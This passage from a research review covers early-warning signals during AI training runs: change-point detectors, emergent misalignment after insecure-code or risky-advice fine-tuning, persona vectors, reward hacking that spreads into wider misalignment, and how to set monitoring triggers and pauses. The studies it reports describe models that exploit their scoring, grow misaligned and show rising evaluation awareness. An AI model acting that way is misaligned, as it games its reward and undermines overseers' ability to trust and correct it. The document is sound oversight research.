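In 34 categories, the model preferred the correct sentences early and kept doing so. In nine, it preferred the incorrect sentences early but the correct ones by the end. In the remaining 24, it settled early on the wrong preference and kept it. Manna and colleagues suggest that common word pairs caused the wrong preference in some of these categories. Other categories have flaws, such as using different verbs in the correct and incorrect sentences, so a wrong preference can come from the test rather than the model.

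A change point can therefore mark the moment when a model settles on a mistake. Detecting it could help developers decide when to change the training data, but the researchers have not yet tested doing so.

The detectors often gave different timings. For the nine categories that the model got right only late in training, CUSUM put the average change point at step 20,367 of 30,800, while a second method, from the ruptures software library, put it at step 6,994. For one type of question, CUSUM gave step 350 and ruptures gave step 9,750.

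The CUSUM formula may be part of the reason. It compares plain averages, and near either end of the run one of them covers only a few checkpoints, so chance can produce a large difference there. Several of its estimates are at step 350, and others at steps 28,000 or 30,000. It also always returns a change point, even if the curve only fluctuates randomly.

Like the LLC's stage boundaries, these change points are easier to find after a run than during it. During a run, a team would need several more scores after a real change to distinguish it from noise, so they would detect it at least a few checkpoints late.

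### Abrupt changes in harmful fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task produces broadly harmful behaviour. Emergent misalignment is useful for testing developmental signals because researchers can reproduce it in a short training run and save many checkpoints.

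Edward Turner and colleagues reported that the change could be abrupt. They used a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In its simplest form, the addition to a weight matrix consists of two vectors, so researchers can follow its direction step by step. If v is one of these vectors, the cosine similarity between these two differences shows whether training is changing course:

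vₜ₋₅ − vₜ and vₜ₊₅ − vₜ

The measure is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angle turn and +1 for a complete reversal. Turner and colleagues saw a sharp turn and a spike in the gradient norm around the onset of misalignment. A team could calculate the measure without knowing what behaviour to expect, but would have to wait five steps for the later value.

A replication did not support using these measurements as warnings. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the sequence in the opposite order. At every 25th checkpoint, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

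Training on the risky advice made the model misaligned, but the sharp turn at about step 200 of the first phase didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases, the measure rose and fell regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had an unrelated spike at about step 200 and others near steps 700 and 1,400, when the researchers changed the training data, so an alarm on the gradient norm would mainly have detected changes they already knew about.

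This result comes from only one model family, and the comparison is imperfect because it uses two different runs. Rao and colleagues compared the turn at step 200, from a run with the simplest form of LoRA, with misalignment scores from a run with a larger addition to the weights. They say they found the same lack of correspondence in all the configurations they examined.

They also nearly drew the wrong conclusion from the model's behaviour. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

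There is some evidence that the gradient norm can give an earlier warning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites Arnold and Lörch's 2025 finding that behaviour changed well after the gradient norm peaked. But in the same work, alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. A general measure of change would therefore respond mostly to changes that have little to do with safety.

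### Testing for misalignment at each checkpoint

The largest checkpoint study of emergent misalignment measured only behaviour. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment. To separate emergent misalignment from the general effects of fine-tuning, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code.

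GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original study. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B did so in both of their training runs. Three others did so in one run of two.

For the open models, the researchers also tested checkpoints within each run, which lasted about 40 steps. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 with no significant loss of alignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Someone monitoring only the task score would have had no warning, because the score had nearly stopped changing before the misalignment appeared.

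| | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| How common misalignment was | 28% of runs | All 12 models |
| Average task progress when it emerged | 93% | 38.6% |
| Could stopping early avoid it and keep at least 90% of task performance? | In 5 of 7 affected runs | Never |

Medical advice is closer in subject to the alignment questions, which may explain why misalignment appeared sooner. Other training data may not produce a gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. The medical results and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show that small models can become misaligned too.

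This kind of monitoring is direct, but it needs suitable questions and, in this design, a second model trained on harmless data. Its sensitivity also depends on the size of the test. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the comparison model, so a small decline could have begun before they detected it. On a truthfulness test, 13 runs on insecure code became significantly less truthful, while the alignment test found seven that became misaligned, so a team running only one of the tests would have missed some of the changes.

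### Tracking a trait with persona vectors

Persona vectors could make it cheaper to look for unwanted traits. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait. It does this by comparing average activations in responses that show the trait with those in responses that don't:

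v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

At each checkpoint, the team can give the model a fixed set of prompts and measure how far its activations have moved along v. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2025. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they found that this movement correlated strongly with personality changes from fine-tuning. This supports using v to measure a trait, but it doesn't establish that the activations move before the behaviour changes.

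The method may be more useful before fine-tuning starts. Runjin Chen and colleagues projected training examples onto the vector and could identify whole datasets and individual examples likely to produce the trait. Adding the vector to the model's activations during training also limited how much of the trait the model acquired. A developer that does this should turn the addition off before taking readings, because the added vector would otherwise affect them.

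A persona vector can only track a trait that someone has thought to describe. Like an activation classifier, it can also become outdated during training, because a feature's direction may keep changing even after its meaning has stabilised. A team would then need to extract the vector again from later checkpoints.

A related detector, from Fierro and Roger (2025), compares the direction of a model's weight changes during fine-tuning with a direction associated with misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein consider this a promising way to choose checkpoints without generating and judging answers, but note that the evidence is limited to 7-billion-parameter models.

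### When reward hacking spreads

Emergent misalignment can also come from RL, without demonstrations of harmful behaviour. In an experiment reported in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL in coding environments that Anthropic used for its production models. As the model learned to exploit the scoring, it also became more misaligned on tests unrelated to coding.

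Here the two behaviours appeared together, so the rate of reward hacking could serve as a practical signal. A team can look for cheating in the transcripts the run already produces, and a sudden rise would be a reason to run wider alignment tests. But the team needs a way to recognise cheating, because it can't be identified from the reward alone.

Outside Anthropic, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have tried to reproduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report finding some, and they have released code, data and model checkpoints. Others can use these to test whether an internal signal changes before the model starts to cheat.

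One study has tried to predict reward hacking from the course of training. According to Barez and colleagues, Abahana and colleagues (2026) studied models trained by RL on human preferences, and defined reward hacking as a rise in reward while the quality of the answers, as human users would see it, fell. Their predictor used measurements such as the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model had drifted from its starting point, and the diversity of its outputs.

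Given one case that later led to reward hacking and one that didn't, the predictor would rate the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The measurements don't require anyone to know which exploit the model will find, but fitting the predictor requires earlier runs in which someone has already identified reward hacking.

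## Whether large training runs change abruptly

A detector of abrupt change is useful only if the changes that matter are abrupt. If a model gradually gets better at cyber attacks, regular tests will catch the improvement partway, but if it improves all at once between two tests, the developer will find out only afterward.

The best-documented abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads early in pre-training. Researchers disagree about whether benchmark skills also appear suddenly, partly because the scoring method can create or hide a jump. Fast changes also occur later in training, but many follow the developer's deliberate changes to the data or training method.

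### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens in the context, as Hoogland and colleagues later did. In models with more than one layer, the gap stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and hardly changed afterwards. Induction heads formed in the same window, which came 1 to 2 per cent of the way through the larger runs.

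The loss curve has a small bump at this point, where the loss falls more steeply than before or after. Because the loss averages over all predictions, a change shows up in the curve only if it affects many of them. Some predictions got worse. For example, the opening of a Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and the models became worse at predicting the "Potter" in that first "Mrs Potter".

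The researchers also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. An induction head normally needs two layers, because it relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could do both jobs, the jump also appeared in one-layer models, and it came earlier in deeper ones. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads showed that almost all the use of earlier text depended on them.

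The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers trained each model only once and saved checkpoints of the large ones only each time the number of steps doubled. For all but the two largest, this put checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so just one fell inside the window. These checkpoints can't show whether the change took a few hundred steps or several thousand. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* acknowledges that a coincidence across only 15 points in time is weaker evidence. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, consider the evidence for induction heads robust but say that researchers know relatively little about how they emerge.

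### How scoring can create a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. The definition compares models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, accuracy can jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting a whole answer of n tokens right is:

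P = pⁿ

| Accuracy per token | 10-token answer fully correct | 50-token answer fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and token errors are independent, a rise in per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the score from 35 to 90 per cent. If a developer tests one model at each end of that range and none in between, the ability seems to appear suddenly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) includes this sparse sampling in its account of the argument.

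Such a jump can still matter. If a cyber attack takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a rise in the success rate from 8 to 61 per cent is a real increase in danger. But a team could anticipate that rise by scoring the individual steps, without any signal from inside the model.

### Whether smoother scoring removes the jump

Critics reply that some discontinuities remain. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet as examples.

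A score can also look smooth because it measures the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a word-unscrambling task where exact matches appeared suddenly. Token edit distance, which measures how far an answer is from the correct one, improved steadily at first and then levelled off. But it barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact matches, so it would be a poor predictor of when models start solving the task.

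*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A 100 per cent averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

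The same paper compares checkpoints by their pre-training loss. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, began to improve only after the loss fell below a threshold. The threshold also appeared with continuous scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the resulting definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This version is more useful for monitoring because it also applies to checkpoints within a run.

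However, a skill that depends sharply on the loss can still take a long time to develop. In the second phase of the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training, the loss fell from 1.01 at step 50,000 to 0.98 at step 240,000. If a skill went from absent to complete while the loss fell by 0.01, the change would take about 63,000 steps at that rate, or 2 trillion tokens. The team's milestone checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart, would record about a dozen intermediate stages.

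Lu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, attribute apparent emergence to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. If they are right, some jumps show that a model has become better at using the examples in its prompt, and more careful elicitation might have revealed the ability earlier.

Small models provide some evidence of jumps that all-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks several continuous measures, including average word length and vocabulary makeup. They shifted together in a narrow window that didn't stand out in the ordinary loss curve. This doesn't show that large models change in the same way.

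### Chance differences between runs

Plots of ability against model size usually show one training run per size, so they hide another source of jumps, the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of seeds, then tested them on longer sums than any they had trained on.

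At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with model size, although the first successes appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer. The split remained when the researchers scored answers on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, instead of by exact match.

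Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent and failed runs score 0. If increasing model size raises the chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, the average score rises from 27 to 54 per cent. But a developer that trains one model of each size might see the score jump from 0 to 90 per cent, or not change at all.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model. They made 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each with its final attention layer and output layer randomly reset, and trained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 5 per cent of the data were questions, most versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 per cent, one group scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. When questions made up more than 20 per cent of the data, all 80 versions scored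 around 25 per cent or higher.

This experiment is mostly about learning an answer format, and it varies the data rather than the training time. Still, it suggests that a smaller model's failure at a task is weak evidence that the next model will fail. A frontier developer can rarely afford a second full run to find out how much of a result was due to chance.

### Why a predictable loss doesn't make skills predictable

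The overall loss is much easier to predict. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models of different sizes follow almost the same loss curve after a simple rescaling, which they call collapse, if developers set the learning rate and related settings optimally for the amount of data. The loss curves of the Llama 2 models, whose settings did not follow this rule, don't collapse.

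*K2-Horizon* reports the same pattern at production scale, in four models of 3.7 to 36 billion parameters trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The team divided each model's loss by its median over the last 1 per cent of steps. This makes the curves meet at the end, but they also nearly coincided earlier in training. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on identical batches, as were the 7B and 32B models, but curves from different pairs also agreed.

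This comparison has two limits as evidence about abrupt change. It starts after the learning-rate warm-up, about 60 billion tokens into each run, so it leaves out the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. The rescaling also uses the final loss, which a team monitoring a live run would have to estimate.

A smooth loss curve could hide sudden changes in skills. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and the model's loss on those tokens suddenly falls from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.00004. The K2-Horizon flagship's loss typically fluctuates by about 0.012, or 300 times as much. If the model learned a thousand such skills at different times, the curve would decline smoothly by a total of 0.04. Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the loss curve.

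Skills also respond differently to scale. The K2 Team found that mathematics data helped small models quickly but then added little more, while web text became more useful as models grew. In its forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model, the data mixture that worked best at 1.5 billion parameters ranked last of three, although only about two points separated the best from the worst. A score can also drop sharply while the loss stays smooth, as the MMLU-Pro score did during the 3.7B model's mid-training.

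### When transitions happen

| Change | When it happened | What the developer had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B learned subject-verb agreement | 0.1 to 4 billion tokens | Nothing known |
| Induction heads formed in the models of Olsson and colleagues | 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | Nothing that explains the timing |
| K2-V2 began to solve competition mathematics | Mid-training | The training data |
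| K2-Horizon flagship rose from 78.1 to 84.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond | Last stage of mid-training | Started a new training stage |
| A DeepSeek model became misaligned | After step 8 of about 40 in fine-tuning | Started training on insecure code |

The first two changes came when the models were still learning basic language, long before they could be dangerous. The later changes are more relevant to safety, and the developers knew when they might occur. The flagship's score on GPQA Diamond barely changed during the third stage of mid-training, then rose by almost 7 points in the fourth, which used only about 1 per cent of the tokens the model had seen by then. Testing at the end of each stage detected the rise but can't show whether it was sudden within the stage.

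Other late changes come in the middle of a stage, such as the 3.7B model's drop on MMLU-Pro. RL could also produce jumps that can't be predicted from the training schedule. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each task and succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Only about 0.08 per cent of the groups of eight contain a success. The model learns nothing from the rest, because all eight attempts score the same. At one success in 100, the share of groups with a success is 8 per cent, and at one in 10, it is 57 per cent. Each improvement therefore gives the model more successes to learn from, so a skill can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. A way of cheating can spread in the same way. Olsson and colleagues mention reward hacking as a problem that can emerge in a phase change.

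This is a reason to expect abrupt changes in RL, but it doesn't show that they are common. Larger groups and partial credit would make learning start earlier and more gradually. The rise in evaluation awareness during OpenAI's experimental run shows that behaviour can change substantially during RL, but the starting and final figures alone can't show how suddenly it changed.

### The width of a transition and the spacing of tests

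SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, argued that OpenAI's old rule of testing at every doubling of effective compute was safer than Anthropic's fourfold interval. It said that in-context learning had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another important change might take a threefold increase or less.

Olsson and colleagues' window runs from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which roughly doubles the compute used for a model of fixed size. The text of their paper doesn't give a fivefold figure, and SaferAI may have counted a wider stretch of the curve. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the stage in which induction heads developed also covered a doubling, from step 8,500 to 17,000.

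The narrower window makes SaferAI's concern stronger. Suppose a transition spans a w-fold increase in compute, tests come at every k-fold increase, and w is smaller than k. If the transition is equally likely to begin at any point between tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls inside it is:

chance = ln w / ln k

The chance that a test falls during a twofold transition is 50 per cent with a fourfold interval between tests and 39 per cent with a sixfold interval. With a twofold interval, a test would always fall during the transition, though perhaps too near its start to detect anything.

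The timing of induction heads is a poor guide to how long a later transition would take. If a later transition also required a doubling of training and began halfway through the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training, it would last until the end. The team would save about 45 milestone checkpoints in that time, enough to follow the change with ordinary tests.

If the later transition instead took 2.5 billion tokens, as the formation of induction heads did, it would last about 75 of the flagship's steps. Even with checkpoints 250 steps apart, there would be only a 30 per cent chance that one fell during the transition. A team would usually see the model only before and after the change, and any earlier warning would have to come from measurements it took between checkpoints.

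## Turning a signal into extra testing or a pause

A developmental signal is useful to a safety team only if the team has decided in advance what to do when the signal changes. A rule that links a measurement to an action is called a trigger. Over a long training run, even a fairly accurate signal would produce several false alarms, so a signal by itself can justify keeping more checkpoints and running more tests, but seldom a pause.

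The closest published design is in *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that a US regulator approve the training of any model planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Before the run, the developer would predict the model's test scores at checkpoints, give each prediction a tolerance range, and justify it with scaling laws or results from earlier models. During the run, it would use small tests very often, medium-sized tests often and the full set at regular intervals. If a score fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise its predictions for later checkpoints. A board of outside experts and officials could pause training in extreme cases, for example if the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further.

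Those triggers depend on test scores. Kendiukhov suggests also watching a run for the circuits or phase transitions behind abilities such as deception and autonomous hacking, which could give an earlier warning. However, Barez and colleagues say the main goal of developmental research is scientific explanation, rather than predicting capabilities or intervening in them. A team that wants to use the field's measurements as alarms has to build those alarms itself.

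### Designing a trigger

A team should choose a signal by starting with the harm it wants to catch. If it worries that its model will learn to carry out cyber attacks, it could track the loss on security write-ups, or the LLC, which isn't tied to any subject. The LLC might reflect a change that nobody thought to test for, but a rise in it could have many causes. The team should write down why it expects the signal to change before the harmful ability appears, and which test would confirm that the ability is there, because without that test it can't tell a true alarm from a false one.

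Next, the team needs a baseline of the values it would expect if nothing unusual happened. An earlier run of the same size would be ideal, but smaller runs on the same recipe are usually more practical. Smaller runs work well for predicting the loss, since the rescaled loss curves of four K2-Horizon models nearly coincide. It is less clear whether they can also predict the LLC or the similarity of activations.

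The baseline also determines the threshold. Suppose the smaller runs departed from their forecasts with a standard deviation of 4 units. If these errors follow a bell curve, limits 7.8 units above and below the forecast will produce false alarms at 5 per cent of the checkpoints where nothing relevant has changed. Limits of 10.3 units will reduce that to 1 per cent. The team needs a lower limit as well as an upper one because the LLC can fall while a model becomes less reliable on unusual inputs, as it did in Hoogland and colleagues' regression model. Extreme errors are often more common than a bell curve implies, so the team should check these rates on runs it didn't use to set the limits.

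A developer has to do all of this before training starts, because an alarm during an expensive run is easy to explain away. A developer that could face a pause also has a reason to choose generous thresholds. In *Certified Safe*, the regulator would examine the evidence for each prediction and probably reject an application it could not verify. Without a regulator, a developer could give its thresholds to its home government before the run. Belfield already recommends that companies say in advance which teams will test a model and how long those teams will have, so that others can later check whether the companies kept to their plans.

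### Where triggers belong in a run

| Point in the run | Best use of testing and signals | What could look like development |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | Check that the signal registers known changes, such as induction heads | Learning-rate warm-up |
| Change of data mixture | Test before and after, then set a new baseline | A different loss on different text |
| Learning-rate decay | Test at the end of the decay | Weights settling as the updates shrink |
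| Start of RL | Test, keep checkpoints closer together and monitor actions live | A new answer format or longer answers |
| New tools or environments | Test before the model gets access | Higher scores from unchanged weights |

All of these points except early pre-training are in the developer's plan, so the team can schedule a test without waiting for an alarm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) similarly calls for lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each post-training phase, and before a model gets new tools, reaches new teams or runs significant internal operations. New capabilities on benchmarks also trigger tests. The framework is a sample text for developers and does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal policy.

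A scheduled test is the only option for new tools, because giving a model access to a tool doesn't change its weights, and so doesn't change a signal computed from them.

Developmental signals are most useful in the long stretches between planned events and hardest to interpret when several things change at once. In the first stage of mid-training, the *K2-Horizon* flagship received new data, its context window grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and its learning rate fell to 10 per cent of the peak. An alarm during that stage would have had at least three ordinary explanations.

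### How many alarms would be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare the changes are, as well as on how good the signal is. If a team reads the signal at n checkpoints and m of them coincide with a change that matters, the share is:

share correct = dm / (dm + f(n − m))

Here d is the chance of detecting a real change, and f is the chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has 90 milestone checkpoints, as the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training did, and two changes that matter, each with an 80 per cent chance of detection.

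| False-alarm rate and checkpoints read | True alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 90 milestones | 1.6 | 4.4 | 27% |
| 1%, 90 milestones | 1.6 | 0.9 | 65% |
| 1%, all 1,800 checkpoints | 1.6 | 18 | 8% |

If reading more checkpoints doesn't help the team detect the two changes, as in the last row, the team would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 per cent to get the same 65 per cent. A team that reads the signal more often therefore has to set stricter limits. Even the best of these cases leaves a 36 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two changes, if the two detections are independent.

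Other fields have the same problem. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting network intruders needs a very low false-alarm rate because intrusions are rare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, says that the data-mining detectors popular at the time never became practical because they produced too many false alarms. He thinks people still don't appreciate how low the rate has to be. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), on software that looks for damage in structures, describes the underlying mistake as assuming that an alarm from an accurate detector probably means the event has happened, while overlooking how rare the event is.

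A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose the team follows each alarm at the 5 per cent level with a quick test that also detects 80 per cent of real changes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average, 1.28 true alarms and 0.22 false ones would pass both checks, so 85 per cent would be correct, but the overall detection rate would fall to 64 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail for different reasons. The second check adds little if, for example, a change of data mixture disrupts both.

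### What each alarm justifies

A response is worth making if p × B > C, where p is the chance that the alarm is correct, B is the benefit of responding to a real change, and C is the cost of the response. The benefit has to be at least 3.75 times the cost if p is 27 per cent, and about 1.55 times the cost if p is 65 per cent.

| What has happened | Response |
|---|---|
| One reading is outside the 5 per cent limits | Stop deleting recent checkpoints and read the signal on each of them |
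| The nearby checkpoints agree | Run the cheap tests |
| A reading is outside the 1 per cent limits, or a cheap test departs from its forecast | Run the full evaluation on a copy while training continues |
| The evaluation reaches the danger threshold, less a safety margin, or can't rule it out | Pause |

Alarms that are right about a quarter of the time are good enough for the first two responses, which mostly use storage and automated tests. Alarms that are right about two thirds of the time can justify a full evaluation. The first response has to come before the training software deletes the checkpoints between milestones.

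A pause adds protection only against harm that could occur before the evaluation ends, because the team can already run the evaluation on a copy of the model. The large loss that the formula assigns to a catastrophe therefore doesn't justify a pause by itself at either level. During pre-training, the main risk is that someone steals a more capable model. During an RL run, the model is already acting, so the team should stop the model's attempts or remove its tools while investigating. OpenAI requires staff to pause after 30 minutes unless they can show that an alert is false. That rule suits RL runs because the monitor has flagged a specific action.

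Evaluating a copy while training continues can produce results that are already out of date. If pre-training takes 100 days and the evaluation takes two weeks, the model completes another 14 per cent of its training before the results arrive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case that allows for further training on the order of 10 per cent of the pre-training compute, after which the developer must write a new one. With that allowance, the evaluation would be out of date four days before it finished. The team could set a similar allowance in advance and have the run stop automatically if it reaches the limit before the results are ready.

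The European Code of Practice already supports this kind of escalation. Companies that sign it must widen or deepen their assessment, or carry out a full one, depending on what lighter tests show (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy also moved from preliminary testing to a comprehensive evaluation, and then to a decision about the model's capabilities (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025).

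The threshold for a pause should be well below the dangerous level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that halts development only once a model has passed its critical threshold, because the model could be dangerous before anyone detects that it has passed. The Code addresses this by requiring a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that don't bring out the model's full ability. It also requires companies to act when they can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable.

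### Who can pause a run and what permits a restart

A pause rule needs a named person with the means to carry it out. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out how a single large AI project could be governed. The country's president could order an immediate halt, but the data centre would have no outside network connection, so a designated person inside the project would have to carry out the order. A supermajority of the project's board would also have to approve the start of pre-training and, later, the move to post-training.

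Company policies differ in how firmly they tie results to decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), one framework makes a named officer responsible for implementing the policy. Another accepts that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark, so a bad result might not stop anything.

It makes sense to let one person on call stop a run but to require agreement from people outside the training team to restart it. A mistaken pause wastes time and money, but restarting by mistake could lead to the harm the trigger is meant to prevent. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases, which offer a suitable starting point for the restart decision. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it isn't, and an independent reviewer examines the argument before the decision-makers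 see it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and review.

An alarm that nobody can explain is harder to act on. *Certified Safe* accepts that a developer may be unable to say why a model performed unexpectedly, and would let accurate revised predictions restore confidence. But a paused run produces no new checkpoints to compare with those predictions. The developer could resume training for a short, fixed stretch under tighter security and check the predictions before going further. If the evaluation has found a dangerous ability that the developer can't yet control, the developer could instead roll back to a checkpoint from before the change and alter the data or the training tasks.

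*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from GovAI, would extend a pause beyond one company. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer would pause some of its work and notify other developers, who would pause related work. They would resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. The notice should wait for the full evaluation rather than rely on a developmental signal, because one false alarm could stop work at several companies.

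### Replaying past runs

A team can test a trigger on finished runs before relying on it. The team fixes the signal, its settings and the threshold, then chooses a run it has not studied. It gives the checkpoints in order to someone who doesn't know when the model's behaviour changed. At each checkpoint, that person decides whether to raise an alarm, using only that checkpoint and earlier ones. This rules out the smoothing that made stage boundaries easier to find in the published LLC curves. A separate group runs ordinary tests on every checkpoint and records when each ability appears.

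The comparison gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a lead time:

lead time = step at which an ordinary test first detects the change − step at which the alarm is ready

Lead time runs from when the signal is ready, so an LLC estimate that takes a day to compute gives one day less warning. If the lead time is usually zero or negative, the signal may help explain a change, but it isn't an early warning.

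K2-Horizon is the best public material for this exercise at large scale. Five of its models have between 68 and 70 public checkpoints each, covering every stage of training, and the smallest has 36. The shared training data also help separate some causes of an alarm. For example, the 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches, so an alarm at the same step in both would suggest that the data caused it. The older Pythia models are better for testing whether a signal registers basic changes, such as the formation of induction heads, because their early checkpoints are closely spaced.

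No developer has published a series of frontier checkpoints marked with the point where a dangerous ability appeared. But outsiders could run their own cyber or biology tests on the K2-Horizon checkpoints. The checkpoints from Golechha and colleagues would suit a replay of RL.

Even a good test result would leave a signal's error rates uncertain. If a signal raised no false alarms at 88 quiet checkpoints, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 quiet checkpoints with no false alarms. K2-Horizon's six models have 380 public checkpoints between them, but neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and so provide less evidence than independent ones. Detection rates are even harder to establish. A signal that caught 8 of 10 known changes could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44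 to 97 per cent.

### How triggers fail

Changes to the training recipe can look like development. Someone looking for plateaus could have mistaken the stalled parameter norm late in the *K2-V2* run for the end of a developmental stage. In K2-Horizon's 0.9B model, maths RL on a late mid-training checkpoint made the model's outputs lose most of their variety (entropy collapse). Many measures of internal change would probably have registered this, although it was a training failure.

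Alarms caused by a recipe change tend to cluster around entries in the engineers' change log. To check, the team can train two copies of the last checkpoint for a few hundred steps, one with the old recipe and one with the new. If only the copy with the new recipe sets off the alarm, the recipe change caused it. The team should still run the tests that need little compute, because a new recipe can also give the model new abilities, as mid-training did for K2-V2 in mathematics.

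A trigger can miss gradual change. Suppose an alarm requires a jump of 5 units between neighbouring milestones, and the signal rises by 1 unit each time. After 40 milestones, the signal has risen 40 units without an alarm. The failure shows up when a scheduled test finds a large improvement after a period without alarms. A second rule that compares each checkpoint with the last fully evaluated one would have raised an alarm at the fifth or sixth milestone.

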